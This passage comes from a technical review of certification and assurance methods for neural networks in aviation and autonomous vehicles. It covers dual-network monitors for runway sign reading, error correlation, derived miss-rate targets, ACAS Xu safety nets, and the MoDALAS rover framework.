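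Because the monitor requires both networks to agree, it marks the output as invalid if one network finds a "do not enter" sign and the other misses it. The pilot then gets no warning unless the aircraft treats the invalid output as a reason for caution. Dmitriev and colleagues do not specify what the aircraft should do in this case.

### What the second network has to justify

Dmitriev and colleagues assessed compliance themselves and left out the objectives for planning, quality assurance and liaison with the certification authority. They report that they directly met 14 of the 23 objectives they examined for DAL C. They covered 4 more, on testing the executable code, by testing the trained networks instead. They justify the remaining 5 with the use of two dissimilar networks and a monitor.

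Their detailed table supports this justification for only four of the five: identifying requirements that arise only during design, tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones, covering the low-level requirements with tests, and covering the code with tests. The fifth concerns how software parts exchange data and control. According to the table, conventional analysis would suffice there, but the study did not include it. The four are the points on which networks fit DO-178C worst, so the argument for DAL C relies heavily on the networks not failing together.

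Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) had proposed this use of architectural mitigation a year earlier in *Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications*. It relies on a rule in the aviation guideline ARP4754A that lets developers build a DAL C system from two DAL D components if these are dissimilar and perform the same function independently, as MathWorks' *Verify an Airborne Deep Learning System* explains. This rule conflicts with EASA's restriction on lowering a network's DAL. MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB, turned the case into a worked example for its customers and added a run-time check for unfamiliar images. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) note that the aviation literature gives engineers relatively little guidance on how architecture affects safety requirements.

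### How shared errors weaken the design

Suppose each network gives a wrong answer with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The probability that both are wrong on the same image is

P(both wrong) = p² + ρ · p(1 − p).

| Correlation ρ | Both wrong if p = 5% | Both wrong if p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.73% | 0.11% |
| 0.6 | 3.1% | 0.60% |

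With p = 1%, the second network reduces the error rate a hundredfold if errors are independent, but removes only about 40% of the errors if their correlation is 0.6. The monitor would detect some joint errors, such as two boxes in different wrong places. It cannot detect a sign that both networks miss, and it cannot detect one that both mislabel, because there are only two labels and both networks would give the same wrong one.

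The value 0.6 comes from an experiment in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021). The experiment used networks trained to classify small images, with varied training data, architectures and initial weights. Even the most diverse networks had a correlation close to 0.60. Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Giving the networks different views of the same object worked better, though not well enough to match independent systems. The datasets were simple academic ones, so the correlation for runway signs may be quite different.

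Knight and Leveson had already found the same problem in ordinary software. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, they asked students at two universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students used the same specification but worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more inputs.

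Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was correct on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened only about 127 times. Programs 8 and 20 came from different universities, yet program 20 failed on all 323 inputs on which program 8 failed. By chance, they would have shared less than one failure on average. Other pairs had few or no failures in common.

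Several programmers had made the same mistakes. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0° or 180°, but more than one programmer forgot to check for 180°. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, leading different people to make mistakes in the same places. They caution that their result applies to one program, and that multiple versions may still improve reliability, though by less than the theory of independent failures predicts. Supporters of the method criticised the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it.

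The sign reader's two networks avoid some shared causes of error. Any unrealistic signs in FlightGear cannot distort the training of the network that learned from X-Plane. But both networks receive images from the same camera, so dirt or glare can affect both. Both datasets also follow the same data requirements, including the 16-metre limit.

Dmitriev and colleagues ran both networks on the same labelled images to set the threshold. They could have counted the joint errors at the same time, but they published only the box overlaps. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at extremely low failure rates. But at the error rates expected of these networks, a few thousand varied images would give a useful estimate of how often they err together.

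### From a safety target to a miss rate

Pai's paper turns a safety target for the aircraft into a maximum miss rate for the network. The example is an emergency braking system that looks for "no entry" signs. Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*, had introduced the example, and Pai corrects part of their analysis. He considers only the system's warnings to the pilot, not its automatic braking, and derives the network's requirements as follows:

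1. A missing warning counts as a minor failure because the pilot is also watching for signs. The target for a minor failure is at most one in 1,000 flight hours.
2. A fault tree, which breaks a failure down into its possible causes, divides this allowance among the parts of the system. The deep-learning component may fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations, or one in 5,000.
3. The component has 12 images in which to confirm the sign. It must detect the sign from up to 85 metres away. At 30 knots, the pilot's three-second reaction uses up 46 metres and braking another 20. The remaining 19 metres last 1.2 seconds, enough for 12 images at ten a second.
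4. The component confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, so it fails after 7 or more misses.

If the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, and the misses are independent, the probability of failure is

P(fail) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. A miss rate of 0.124 just meets the target. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵. The earlier study had accepted a miss rate of 0.19 with 5 detections out of 12. By Pai's method, that gives 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the target. Pai also calculates that testers need about 26,400 independent images to measure the miss rate to within 0.012, with at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of a larger error.

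Pai acknowledges that successive images of the same sign are not independent, but argues that the formula is still suitable for setting requirements if developers verify them on realistic image sequences. That verification is essential. Suppose snow partly covers 1% of signs, and the network misses 90% of the images of these signs but only about 9% of the others. Its overall miss rate is still 10%, which meets the requirement for single images. But the component almost always fails to confirm a snowy sign, so it fails on about 1% of all signs, 50 times the target rate. To show directly, with 95% confidence, that the component meets the target, testers would need about 15,000 independent approaches to a sign without a failure.

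Pai's analysis leaves out false alarms and covers a system with only one network. His method can also show the effect of a monitor that requires two networks to agree. If each network independently misses the sign in 10% of images, both detect it in only 81%. The component then fails to confirm about 0.29% of signs, 14 times the target, even if the monitor never blocks a pair of correct detections. The component would meet the target only if each network missed no more than 6.4% of images. If the networks tend to miss the same images, the monitor blocks fewer warnings, but comparing the networks also reveals fewer errors.

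## Collision avoidance: a network corrected by its own specification

The developers of the sign reader could test only a sample of the images their networks might receive. For collision avoidance between aircraft, engineers can test every input on a fixed grid, because a lookup table gives the right answer for each. They train a network to reproduce the table in less memory. They then compare the two at every grid point and keep the table's answer wherever the network's differs, an arrangement they call a safety net.

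### Tables too large for the aircraft

ACAS X is a family of collision-avoidance systems meant to succeed TCAS II, which today's airliners use. ACAS Xa advises pilots to climb or descend, and ACAS Xu, designed for unmanned aircraft, can also advise turns. To choose a turn advisory, ACAS Xu uses the distance and direction of the other aircraft (the intruder), its relative heading, both speeds, the time until the two lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The output is one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right.

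The designers modeled encounters as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to various next states with known probabilities, and computed in advance the expected cost of every advisory at every grid point. In flight, the software looks up these costs and issues the advisory with the lowest cost. ACAS Xu has one table for each of the five possible previous advisories. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) reports that each table covers nearly 90 million grid points and takes up 944 MB, for a total of 4.7 GB. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) notes that a current flight management computer has 512 MB of memory.

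Researchers at Stanford proposed replacing the tables with 45 small networks, which need only about 3 MB according to Pagetti (2023). But when Boniol and colleagues compared five of these networks with the tables, the networks matched 92% to 99% of the "clear of conflict" entries but only 57% to 70% of the entries that call for a turn. Most entries are "clear of conflict", so a high average accuracy can hide poor performance when a collision is possible.

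Much of the research uses HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems for horizontal and vertical avoidance. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) introduced both. HCAS issues the same five advisories as ACAS Xu but assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. VCAS has nine advisories, such as "do not climb".

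### A safety net with ten inputs

Engineers build and use a safety net in four steps:

1. They train the network on every entry in the table. They hold back no test data, because the network will never have to answer a question outside the table. Overfitting, normally a fault, is welcome here.
2. They run the trained network at every grid point and compare its advisory with the table's.
3. They store each point where the two differ, together with the table's advisory.
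4. In operation, the software first looks for the current input in the store. If it finds an entry, it issues the stored advisory. Otherwise it runs the network.

In an invented example, the only input is the distance to the intruder in thousands of feet, and the advisory is a strong turn (S), a weak turn (W) or clear of conflict (C).

| Distance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
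| Table | S | S | S | W | W | C | C | C | C | C |
| Network | S | S | W | W | W | W | C | C | C | C |
| Store | | | S | | | C | | | | |

The network is right at eight of the ten points, and the store holds the correct advisories for the other two. At 3,000 feet, the software finds an entry and issues a strong turn. At 4,000 feet, it finds no entry, so it runs the network, whose answer the engineers have already checked. All ten advisories are correct. They would also be correct if the network always answered "clear", but the store would then need five entries, so a better network saves memory without making the system more accurate.

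### Checking regions or checking points

The first safety net for ACAS Xu covered whole regions between the grid points. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, de Grancey and colleagues, 2021) fixed both speeds and the time to loss of separation, which left three inputs. The grid divided the space of those inputs into 304,000 boxes. A box passed if every advisory the network could give anywhere inside it appeared in the table for that box. If the table had both "clear" and "weak left", for example, the network could give either but no other advisory.

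A box contains infinitely many points, so this check requires a proof. Damour and colleagues first used DeepPoly, a program that calculates bounds on a network's outputs, but such bounds can be too wide. Suppose one advisory's score is x + 1 and another's is x, with x between 0 and 2. The first score is always higher, but the ranges alone do not show this because 1 to 3 overlaps with 0 to 2. DeepPoly tracks some of the relations between scores but not all, so its result is either "proved" or "unknown". For the unknown boxes, Damour and colleagues used the exact solvers Reluplex and Planet, which work through the possible combinations of active and inactive neurons. DeepPoly took about 15 minutes per network and the exact solvers between 48 and 63 hours. Any box that still failed went into the store.

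Christensen and colleagues report that their two best network designs agreed with the table on 95.4% and 95.8% of entries. In 87% of the boxes the table has only one advisory, so a pass there means exact agreement. In the others, the network's boundary between two advisories may differ slightly from the table's. Variable speeds would increase the number of boxes 121-fold, to 36.8 million, and the exact solvers would need eight to ten months at the same rate.

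In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) avoided this computational burden by checking only the grid points of HCAS and VCAS, each with a single run of the network. They varied the number of layers, the neurons per layer, the activation function and the form of the output, and trained each combination five times. Networks with three to five layers of 50 to 100 neurons gave the smallest systems. Training the networks on the best advisory alone, instead of on the scores of all advisories, also helped.

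| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the store | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The VCAS average is surprisingly low, given that the typical VCAS network had far fewer errors than the typical HCAS network in the search for a good design. A few poor networks among the nine could explain the low average. Both systems return a result in under 60 microseconds on a workstation, and ACAS X requires only one result per second.

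### How much memory the network saves

Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4 GiB that ACAS X needs. The total is about 860 times smaller for HCAS and about 18 times smaller for VCAS. But the 4 GiB are for a much larger system. The five ACAS Xu tables have about 200 times as many grid points as HCAS, and they store a cost for every advisory, while the safety net stores only the best advisory.

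A fairer comparison is with a plain list of the correct advisories in grid order, using one byte for each. This list would take 2.05 MiB for HCAS, less than half the size of the published safety net, and 34.8 MiB for VCAS, less than a sixth. The excess is mainly due to the format of the VCAS store, which uses about 280 bytes per entry. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a compact format would reduce VCAS to about 20 MiB. They present the work as a demonstration of the method and expect a safety net for the complete ACAS X to be considerably larger.

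Boniol and colleagues compressed the real ACAS Xu tables using binary decision diagrams, which are chains of yes-or-no tests on the digits of the input, instead of a neural network. Large areas of each table have the same advisory, so many branches are identical, and the diagram stores each distinct branch only once. The five diagrams take 1.8 to 2.8 MB each, about 12 MB in all, and match the tables at every grid point. On four small computer boards, they ran in 3 to 7 microseconds on average, compared with 72 to 514 for the networks.

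This result weakens the case for using a network here at all. However, the diagrams contain no costs, which ACAS Xu needs to choose an advisory when several intruders are close. The 2026 safety nets also discard the costs, so they should have the same limitation.

### Between the grid points

Real aircraft are almost never exactly on a grid point. In the ten-input example, an intruder might be at 3,400 feet, where nobody has compared the network with the table. The network could give any answer there, even if it is right at 3,000 and 4,000 feet.

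Christensen and colleagues solve this by rounding every input to the nearest grid point before the software consults the store or the network. The software treats 3,400 feet as 3,000 and issues a strong turn. The network therefore receives only inputs that the engineers have checked.

A safety net that rounds to the nearest grid point matches Julian and Kochenderfer's table everywhere, because the table follows the same rule. It can still give a different answer from the original implementations, which, according to Christensen and colleagues, interpolate by blending the scores of neighbouring points. Suppose the strong turn scores 10 at 3,000 feet and 2 at 4,000, while the weak turn scores 9 and 8. At 3,400 feet, rounding uses the scores for 3,000 feet and selects the strong turn. Interpolation gives 6.8 for the strong turn and 8.6 for the weak one, so the original would issue a weak turn.

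The HCAS grid is quite coarse. It has no distances between 13,000 and 15,000 feet, and its directions are 9° apart. If an intruder is 14,000 feet away, the software may therefore place it 1,000 feet too near or too far, and up to 4.5° (about 1,100 feet) to one side. Christensen and colleagues leave a proof for the regions between the grid points to future work. The 2021 box check provides one, but it uses a weaker condition near the boundaries between advisories.

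### The engineering models

In *Applying Model-Based System Engineering and DEVOPS* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2024), the DLR group also used SysML to model an AI-based version of ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu, from its high-level requirements down to its subsystems and through to verification and validation. In a simulator, the system avoided collisions in one horizontal and one vertical scenario, each with several intruders, but two scenarios are little evidence of how often it would fail. In related work, the group generated 1,800 near-collision scenarios from its description of the operating conditions and ran them automatically.

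*Towards Certifiable AI in Aviation* (Christensen, Zaeske and colleagues, 2024) introduced a machine-readable description of the safety net, in a file called the manifest. The manifest lists the inputs, their ranges and grid steps, and which network and store handle each part of the input space. A schema defines what a manifest may contain, much as a metamodel does for a modelling language.

DLR also lists 17 rules for checking a complete safety net. One rule requires at least one network or store to cover every allowed input, and another forbids two networks or two stores from covering the same input. Checking these rules would reveal a forgotten file or an overlap, but not a wrong advisory in the store, because the "Correct Output" rule covers only the output's length and data type. The evidence that the advisories are right comes from the comparison with the table.

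### The argument for certification

Damour and colleagues wrote an assurance case of about 120 elements for the 2021 design, in a notation similar to GSN. Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022), in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, developed the argument into reusable patterns for the industry standard then in preparation (now the draft ARP6983). According to Christensen and colleagues, this version uses GSN. Reduced to its core, the argument runs roughly as follows:

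- Goal 1: The system of network and store meets its requirements. *Context:* the table, which is part of the ACAS Xu standard, defines the correct advisory.
  - Strategy: Argue over the requirements, the network's errors and the behaviour of the whole system.
    - Goal 2: The network, the store and the switch between them each have suitable requirements. *Solution:* requirements derived from the table.
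    - Goal 3: The engineers have found and corrected every situation in which the network gives a wrong advisory. *Solution:* the formal check of the boxes, and the store.
    - Goal 4: The system behaves like the table in complete encounters. *Solution:* simulations that compare the two.

The evidence for Goal 3 is unusually strong for a neural network because it covers the whole input space instead of a sample. The 2021 version also notes the possible objection that agreement with standardised data may not be enough to demonstrate conformity. Gabreau and colleagues add that they interpreted an unfinished standard and may have to revise parts of the argument.

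Christensen and colleagues match the safety net to eleven objectives in EASA's guidance. They argue that the comparison at every grid point satisfies most of these automatically, whichever network design the engineers choose. The table lists the main objectives and the work that remains for each.

| EASA objective | Evidence from the safety net | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Bound the network's loss of performance on new inputs (LM-04) | The loss is zero, because no grid point is new | Points between the grid points |
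| Verify the trained network against its requirements (LM-10) | Comparison with the table at every point | Whether the table is right |
| Verify the network in its final form (IMP-11) | The same comparison | Repeating it on the aircraft's own processor |
| Show that the network is stable (LM-12) | Every edge case on the grid is included | Small sensor errors that move the input to another grid point |
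| Show that it is robust in adverse conditions (LM-13) | A range check detects inputs outside the grid | What the aircraft should do with such inputs |

The comparison must be repeated on the aircraft's processor because a tiny rounding difference can change the advisory when two scores are almost equal. At the speed measured on the workstation, checking all 36.5 million VCAS points would take only about half an hour.

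EASA's proposed new guidance splits the first objective in two, so developers would have to give a bound before testing and confirm it afterwards. The safety net meets the second part, but Christensen and colleagues concede that the bounds available from theory are too loose for the first. The mapping to the objectives is also the group's own assessment. A wrong advisory could be catastrophic, and EASA will not at first accept networks at the two strictest assurance levels.

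### Whether the table is right

A safety net reproduces the table exactly, including any mistakes. Boniol and colleagues used their diagrams to look for such mistakes by checking all five tables against ten properties that researchers had formulated for the Stanford networks. Four properties failed on at least one table, and in each case the program produced a specific encounter as a counterexample.

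These ten properties have become a standard test for programs that verify neural networks. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* uses the first four on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. A property proved for one network may fail elsewhere in the tables without contradiction. But the failures mean that either the tables contain flaws or the properties describe good behaviour inaccurately. Boniol and colleagues leave open whether the tables or the properties should count as the reference.

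Another way to check the advisories is to analyse how the two aircraft move under them. Julian and Kochenderfer did this to prove that the aircraft never come too close. This method checks for collisions directly, so it could reveal a bad advisory even where the network and the table agree, but it depends on assumptions about how the aircraft move.

The sensors are a separate source of error. The DLR study assumes that both aircraft broadcast their positions and that the pilot checks each advisory before following it. If a faulty signal places an intruder on the left when it is on the right, the safety net will issue the advisory that would be correct for an intruder on the left.

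### Why the method does not work for camera images

Pagetti (2022), who worked on the 2021 design, explained the choice of ACAS Xu by calling it the "simplest situation (surrogate model with golden truth)". The "golden truth" is the table, and camera-based functions have no equivalent. A program that could give the right answer for every possible image of a runway sign could replace the network.

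There are also far too many possible camera images to check one by one, and rounding would not reduce them to a manageable grid. A cloud passing over the sun changes nearly every pixel without changing the right answer, while a handful of pixels can determine what a distant sign says.

The method is better suited to networks that replace an existing calculation and have only a few numerical inputs. The Collins function that suggests cruising altitudes may be a candidate, because its network replaces a slower conventional algorithm. Engineers could run that algorithm in advance to produce the table, if a fine enough grid does not have too many points.

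## A rover that evaluates its own requirements while driving

Engineers cannot list a camera network's mistakes in advance, because camera images come with no table of correct answers. A group at Michigan State University instead tries to predict when such a network will perform badly. Its framework, MoDALAS (Model-Driven Assurance for Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems), keeps a model of the requirements in the vehicle's software. During operation, the software checks the requirements against current readings and changes the vehicle's behaviour if one fails. *MoDALAS* (Langford, Chan and colleagues, 2023), published in *Software and Systems Modeling*, extends the first *MoDALAS* paper, which the group presented at a conference in October 2021. The group's example is a rover that drives around a construction site to record the work's progress.

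Software engineers call this kind of model a "model at run time". The models in the earlier cases were used mostly before the vehicle moved. According to *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Cheng, Eder and colleagues, 2015), the main feature of a model at run time is its causal connection with the running system. Changes in the system can update the model, or changes in the model can alter the system.

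### Two linked models

The first model is a safety case in GSN. The published example is small:

- Goal 1: The rover navigates its environment safely.
  - Strategy 1: Validate the rover before operation. *Solution:* formal proofs, test results and simulations.
  - Strategy 2: Analyse the rover during operation.
    - Goal 2: The rover still meets its requirements as conditions change. *Solution:* the evaluation of the goal model.

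The second model, the goal model in the last line, uses KAOS, a method from requirements engineering that breaks a broad goal into requirements for individual components. A goal may need all its subgoals (AND) or only one (OR). An "obstacle" is an event that threatens a goal, and a "resolution" is a further goal that deals with the obstacle. The model also assigns each requirement to the component responsible for it, which KAOS calls an agent.

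Langford and colleagues add a utility function to each goal. This is a formula that uses current readings to calculate whether the rover satisfies the goal, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A program combines these formulas into one long logical expression. Langford (2022), in *Assuring the Robustness and Resiliency of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, a doctoral dissertation, prints this expression for the rover. It requires a working route planner, a working GPS receiver, and a working camera or lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances). It also sets these limits, presumably in metres and metres per second:

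| Situation | Minimum distance from objects | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian detected | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| No pedestrian detected | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Object detector degraded | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Object detector compromised | None stated | 0 |

The first two rows look reversed, because they let the rover drive faster and closer to objects when a pedestrian is present. This may be only a printing error. But if the goal model contained the same error, the software would enforce it, and every evaluation would report that the rover met its requirements.

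### From a dust cloud to a lower speed

The software uses the MAPE-K loop, a common design for self-adaptive systems in which four steps (monitor, analyse, plan and execute) share a store of knowledge. In the article's first scenario, a dump truck raises a cloud of dust as the rover approaches a construction worker.

1. *Monitor:* Small programs collect readings from the sensors. One of them runs the "behaviour oracle", a second neural network that predicts from each camera image how well the object detector will work. Its output changes from category 0 ("little impact") to category 1 ("degraded").
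2. *Analyse:* The change triggers a new evaluation of the goal model. The obstacle "detector degraded" now applies, but the rover does not yet satisfy the resolution, which is to slow down and keep more distance. The software therefore searches a list of prepared responses, called tactics, for one that matches the obstacle. It finds "cautious mode", with a distance of 1.0 and a speed of 0.2.
3. *Plan:* The software translates the tactic into settings for this particular rover, in this case two parameters of its route planner.
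4. *Execute:* It applies the new settings, if necessary after waiting for a safe moment. It should not halt the rover in the middle of a fast turn, for example.

The rover then drives more slowly and keeps farther away from objects. When the dust clears, the oracle returns to category 0 and the software restores the old settings.

The goal model and the tactics stay the same during operation, and only the readings change. Neither depends on the platform, so engineers could reuse them on another vehicle, but they would have to link each variable to the new vehicle's sensors and settings by hand. A wrong link, such as a distance in centimetres where the formula expects metres, could make a goal appear satisfied when it is not.

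### How the oracle learns

Engineers train the oracle to predict the loss of recall, the share of objects that the detector finds. Langford and colleagues use three categories:

| Category | Loss of recall | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0, little impact | Under 5% | None |
| 1, degraded | 5% to under 10% | Slow down and keep more distance |
| 2, compromised | 10% or more | Stop |

The article does not derive these thresholds from a hazard or calculate whether the lower speed compensates for a recall loss of up to 10%.

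The training data come from Enlil, an earlier tool by Langford and Cheng. Engineers describe a condition by a few numbers, such as the angle, density and intensity of rain. Enlil adds the simulated rain to existing photographs, runs the object detector on them and measures its recall. It then uses an evolutionary search to find more examples, combining and altering earlier settings and keeping those that differ most from the ones already found in the same category. The oracle learns from the altered images to estimate both the settings and the category.

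The search is useful because random settings rarely produce some categories. On images from Waymo, a developer of driverless cars, only about one in 60 random lens flares seriously impaired the detector. Langford estimates that random sampling would have needed about 24,000 settings to fill three categories with 400 examples each, while Enlil needed 1,409.

Each category describes the average effect of a condition on a set of validation images. A dust cloud that lowers recall by 3% on average belongs in category 0, even if it hides the only person in the rover's path. Category 0 also only means that the detector works about as well as it does in clear weather. One of the detectors in Langford's experiments found 70% of pedestrians and cyclists in unaltered images, so it would miss three in ten even in a condition that didn't lower its recall.

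### How accurate the oracle is

The *MoDALAS* article gives no accuracy for the rover's oracle, but Langford's dissertation reports tests of similar oracles on two sets of driving images, KITTI and Waymo. These tests use different categories. A condition is "harmful" if it lowers overall recall by more than 5%. A middle category covers conditions that lower recall for pedestrians by more than 1% without being harmful overall, and all other conditions are "harmless". The table gives the share of test images that the oracles classified correctly after training on 1,200 settings.

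| Condition | KITTI, harmful | KITTI, harmless | Waymo, harmful | Waymo, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 98.5% | 76.4% | 97.8% | 76.4% |
| Lens flare | 85.0% | 84.5% | 80.4% | 80.3% |
| Raindrop on the lens | 89.3% | 88.3% | 77.0% | 88.4% |
| Rainfall | 89.7% | 27.3% | 82.1% | 36.0% |

In the middle category, accuracy was 73% to 90% on KITTI and 40% to 81% on Waymo.

The KITTI oracle classified harmless rainfall correctly in only 27% of cases, less than the third expected from random guessing among three categories, and gave a false alarm in the other 73%. A rover with this oracle would slow down or stop in most light rain. Missed alarms are harder to calculate, because an oracle that puts a harmful condition in the middle category still gives a warning. The table therefore gives only an upper limit on the rate of missed alarms, which is highest for raindrops on Waymo images, at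 23%.

Langford also trained oracles on random settings for comparison. At this training size, Enlil's oracles had higher average accuracy for all four conditions on both datasets. But for KITTI rainfall, the oracle trained on random settings raised fewer false alarms, recognising 71.5% of the harmless cases.

These experiments did not include dust, the condition in the rover's first scenario, and the weather was artificial. Langford shows some photographs with real raindrops for which the oracle gave the right warning, but reports no error rate for them.

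As with the Vanderbilt monitors, even a moderate error rate per image can cause frequent false alarms. On KITTI, the oracle gave false warnings for about 15% of images with harmless lens flare. Any change of category triggers a new analysis, and the article describes no rule that requires several warnings in a row first. The hospital shuttle's monitor, by contrast, waits half a second before it brakes.

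### A relaxed braking goal

The 2023 article also uses RELAX, a language for requirements that a system may temporarily fail to meet in full. For example, in "the system shall detect obstacles within 10 metres", engineers can change "within" to "as close as possible to". They don't relax requirements that must always hold. For each relaxed requirement, they state which property of the environment is uncertain, what the system can measure, and how the two are related.

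A relaxed goal has a utility between 0 and 1. A parent goal's utility is the lowest of its subgoals' utilities if it needs all of them, or the highest if it needs only one. Engineers choose a threshold above which the parent goal counts as satisfied.

In the article's third scenario, the goal is sufficient braking power. It has two subgoals:

- *Friction:* The target is 2 newtons. The utility falls evenly from 1 at the target to 0 at 1.5.
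- *Tyre pressure:* The target is 221 kilopascals (kPa). The utility falls evenly to 0 at 14 kPa above or below it.

The friction sensor reads 1.9, which gives (1.9 − 1.5) / 0.5 = 0.8. The article prints 0.799, apparently because the software cut off a rounding error. The tyre reading is 31.9, evidently in pounds per square inch (psi). In that unit, the target is about 32 and the tolerance about 2, so the utility is (31.9 − 30) / 2 = 0.95. The braking goal then has the utility

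min(0.799, 0.95) = 0.799.

This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the rover counts the goal as satisfied and carries on. Under the strict version, both subgoals score 0, and the software would respond to brake failure, for example by calling a human supervisor.

The relaxed goal avoids an unnecessary alarm, but ordinary limits on friction and tyre pressure would do the same. With a threshold of 0.5, the rover passes when, and only when, friction is above 1.75 newtons and tyre pressure is between 214 and 228 kPa. The strict version is also a weak baseline, because it rejects a tyre only 0.1 psi below its target. The intermediate values would be more useful if the software used them to choose between several responses.

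It is also unclear whether these limits are safe. The article leaves an expert to set the threshold and does not relate friction or tyre pressure to stopping distance. The shuttle's braking contract does this for speed and deceleration.

The formulas can contain mistakes too. In the dissertation's listing of the friction formula, the first line compares the reading with the tolerance of 0.5 instead of the target of 2. As printed, the formula would give a reading of 1.0 a score of 1 instead of 0. The published result of 0.799 shows that the rover's software did not follow the listing exactly. Still, a requirement that runs as code needs the same review and testing as any other safety software.

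Engineers set the tolerances in RELAX by hand. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) automates a related step with an algorithm that weakens requirements written in a formal logic until they are consistent with the observed environment and a controller can satisfy them.

### Three scenarios on a small rover

The group built the software into a 1:5-scale vehicle, 1.1 metres long and 0.6 metres wide, with stereo cameras, GPS, motion sensors and optional lidar. Its control software consists of more than 30 programs that exchange data over more than 200 channels. Langford and colleagues had planned a full-scale experiment at a construction site, but COVID-19 restrictions prevented it.

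The published evidence consists of the dust cloud, the relaxed braking goal and one other scenario, in which sunlight reflecting off a parked vehicle's windscreen causes a lens flare. The oracle reports category 2, and the software sets the maximum speed to zero. The rover continues when the flare disappears.

The scenarios illustrate how the parts are meant to work together. The article reports no number of runs, reaction time, or rate of missed or false alarms, so it does not show how often the rover would respond correctly.

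In the lens-flare scenario, a rover that stops because of glare keeps its camera pointed at the glare, and with a maximum speed of zero it cannot drive away by itself. Langford and colleagues expect the flare to end when the sun or the clouds move, but on a cloudless day this could take a long time.

### One network checks another

The design uses one neural network, the oracle, to decide whether to trust another, the detector. Although this may seem circular, the oracle has an easier task, because it has to recognise how thick the dust is while the detector has to find every person behind it. The oracle was also trained on bad weather that was largely missing from the detector's training. It reports the condition it perceives as well as a category, so a supervisor could notice if it reported heavy rain on a dry day.

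But the oracle is another deep-learning component, and engineers need separate evidence that it works. The example safety case has no goal about the oracle's accuracy, even though it uses the evaluation of the goal model as evidence of safety. If the oracle wrongly reports category 0, the goal model evaluates as satisfied, and that evidence is wrong.

The oracle also receives the same images as the detector, whereas two of the Collins taxiing monitors did not use a camera. The rover's optional lidar could provide a similar check on nearby obstacles, though thick dust can disturb lidar too. The most useful test would count how often the detector misses a person while the oracle reports no problem. Langford's experiments instead score the oracle on the average effect of a condition. The 2023 article says future work could assess the oracles with an existing method for benchmarking safety monitors.

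### Conditions nobody simulated

Langford and colleagues designed the oracle for "known unknowns", conditions whose appearance engineers can describe without knowing how they affect the detector. The rover's oracle covers rainfall, dust clouds and lens flares. Engineers can add other conditions, such as snow or smoke, by simulating them, but they have to anticipate each one. If mud splashes onto the lens and nobody has simulated mud, the oracle may report category 0 while the detector misses people.

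This limit is common in self-adaptive systems. According to *Feature-Model-Guided Online Learning for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2019), developers who use model-based adaptation have to anticipate the situations the system may meet. The paper instead proposes letting the system keep learning during operation. That would make the safety case harder to maintain, because the rules for adaptation could change after engineers had tested them.

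A monitor like Vanderbilt's, which measures how unfamiliar an image is, might react to the mud even if nobody had simulated it. But it would not predict how much recall the detector loses, and the rover needs that estimate to choose between slowing down and stopping. The two kinds of monitor could complement each other.

### Switching to another network

MoDALAS can make the rover more cautious, but it cannot improve the detector. The group's next framework can do both. *Anunnaki* (Langford, Zilberman and Cheng, 2024) presents it as a way to coordinate deep-learning components under uncertain conditions. Langford's dissertation describes an earlier version, in which separate programs run the oracles, evaluate the goal model and choose the active network. If an oracle detects rain, the software can replace the standard detector with one retrained on rainy images.

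Engineers can then update the rain detector without retraining the standard one, but they need evidence for each network and for the switch between them. A wrong category from the oracle could now also activate the wrong detector.

The dissertation's example is a different small rover, which warns pedestrians with a buzzer and yellow lights. Its goal model requires a switch to manual control if the oracle reports any category above 0. One of the relaxed goals concerns the number of collisions and apparently still counts as partly satisfied after one or two. This may be acceptable for a small laboratory robot, but on a construction site engineers would have to keep a collision limit strict.

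## Two automotive safety cases: emergency braking and automated parking

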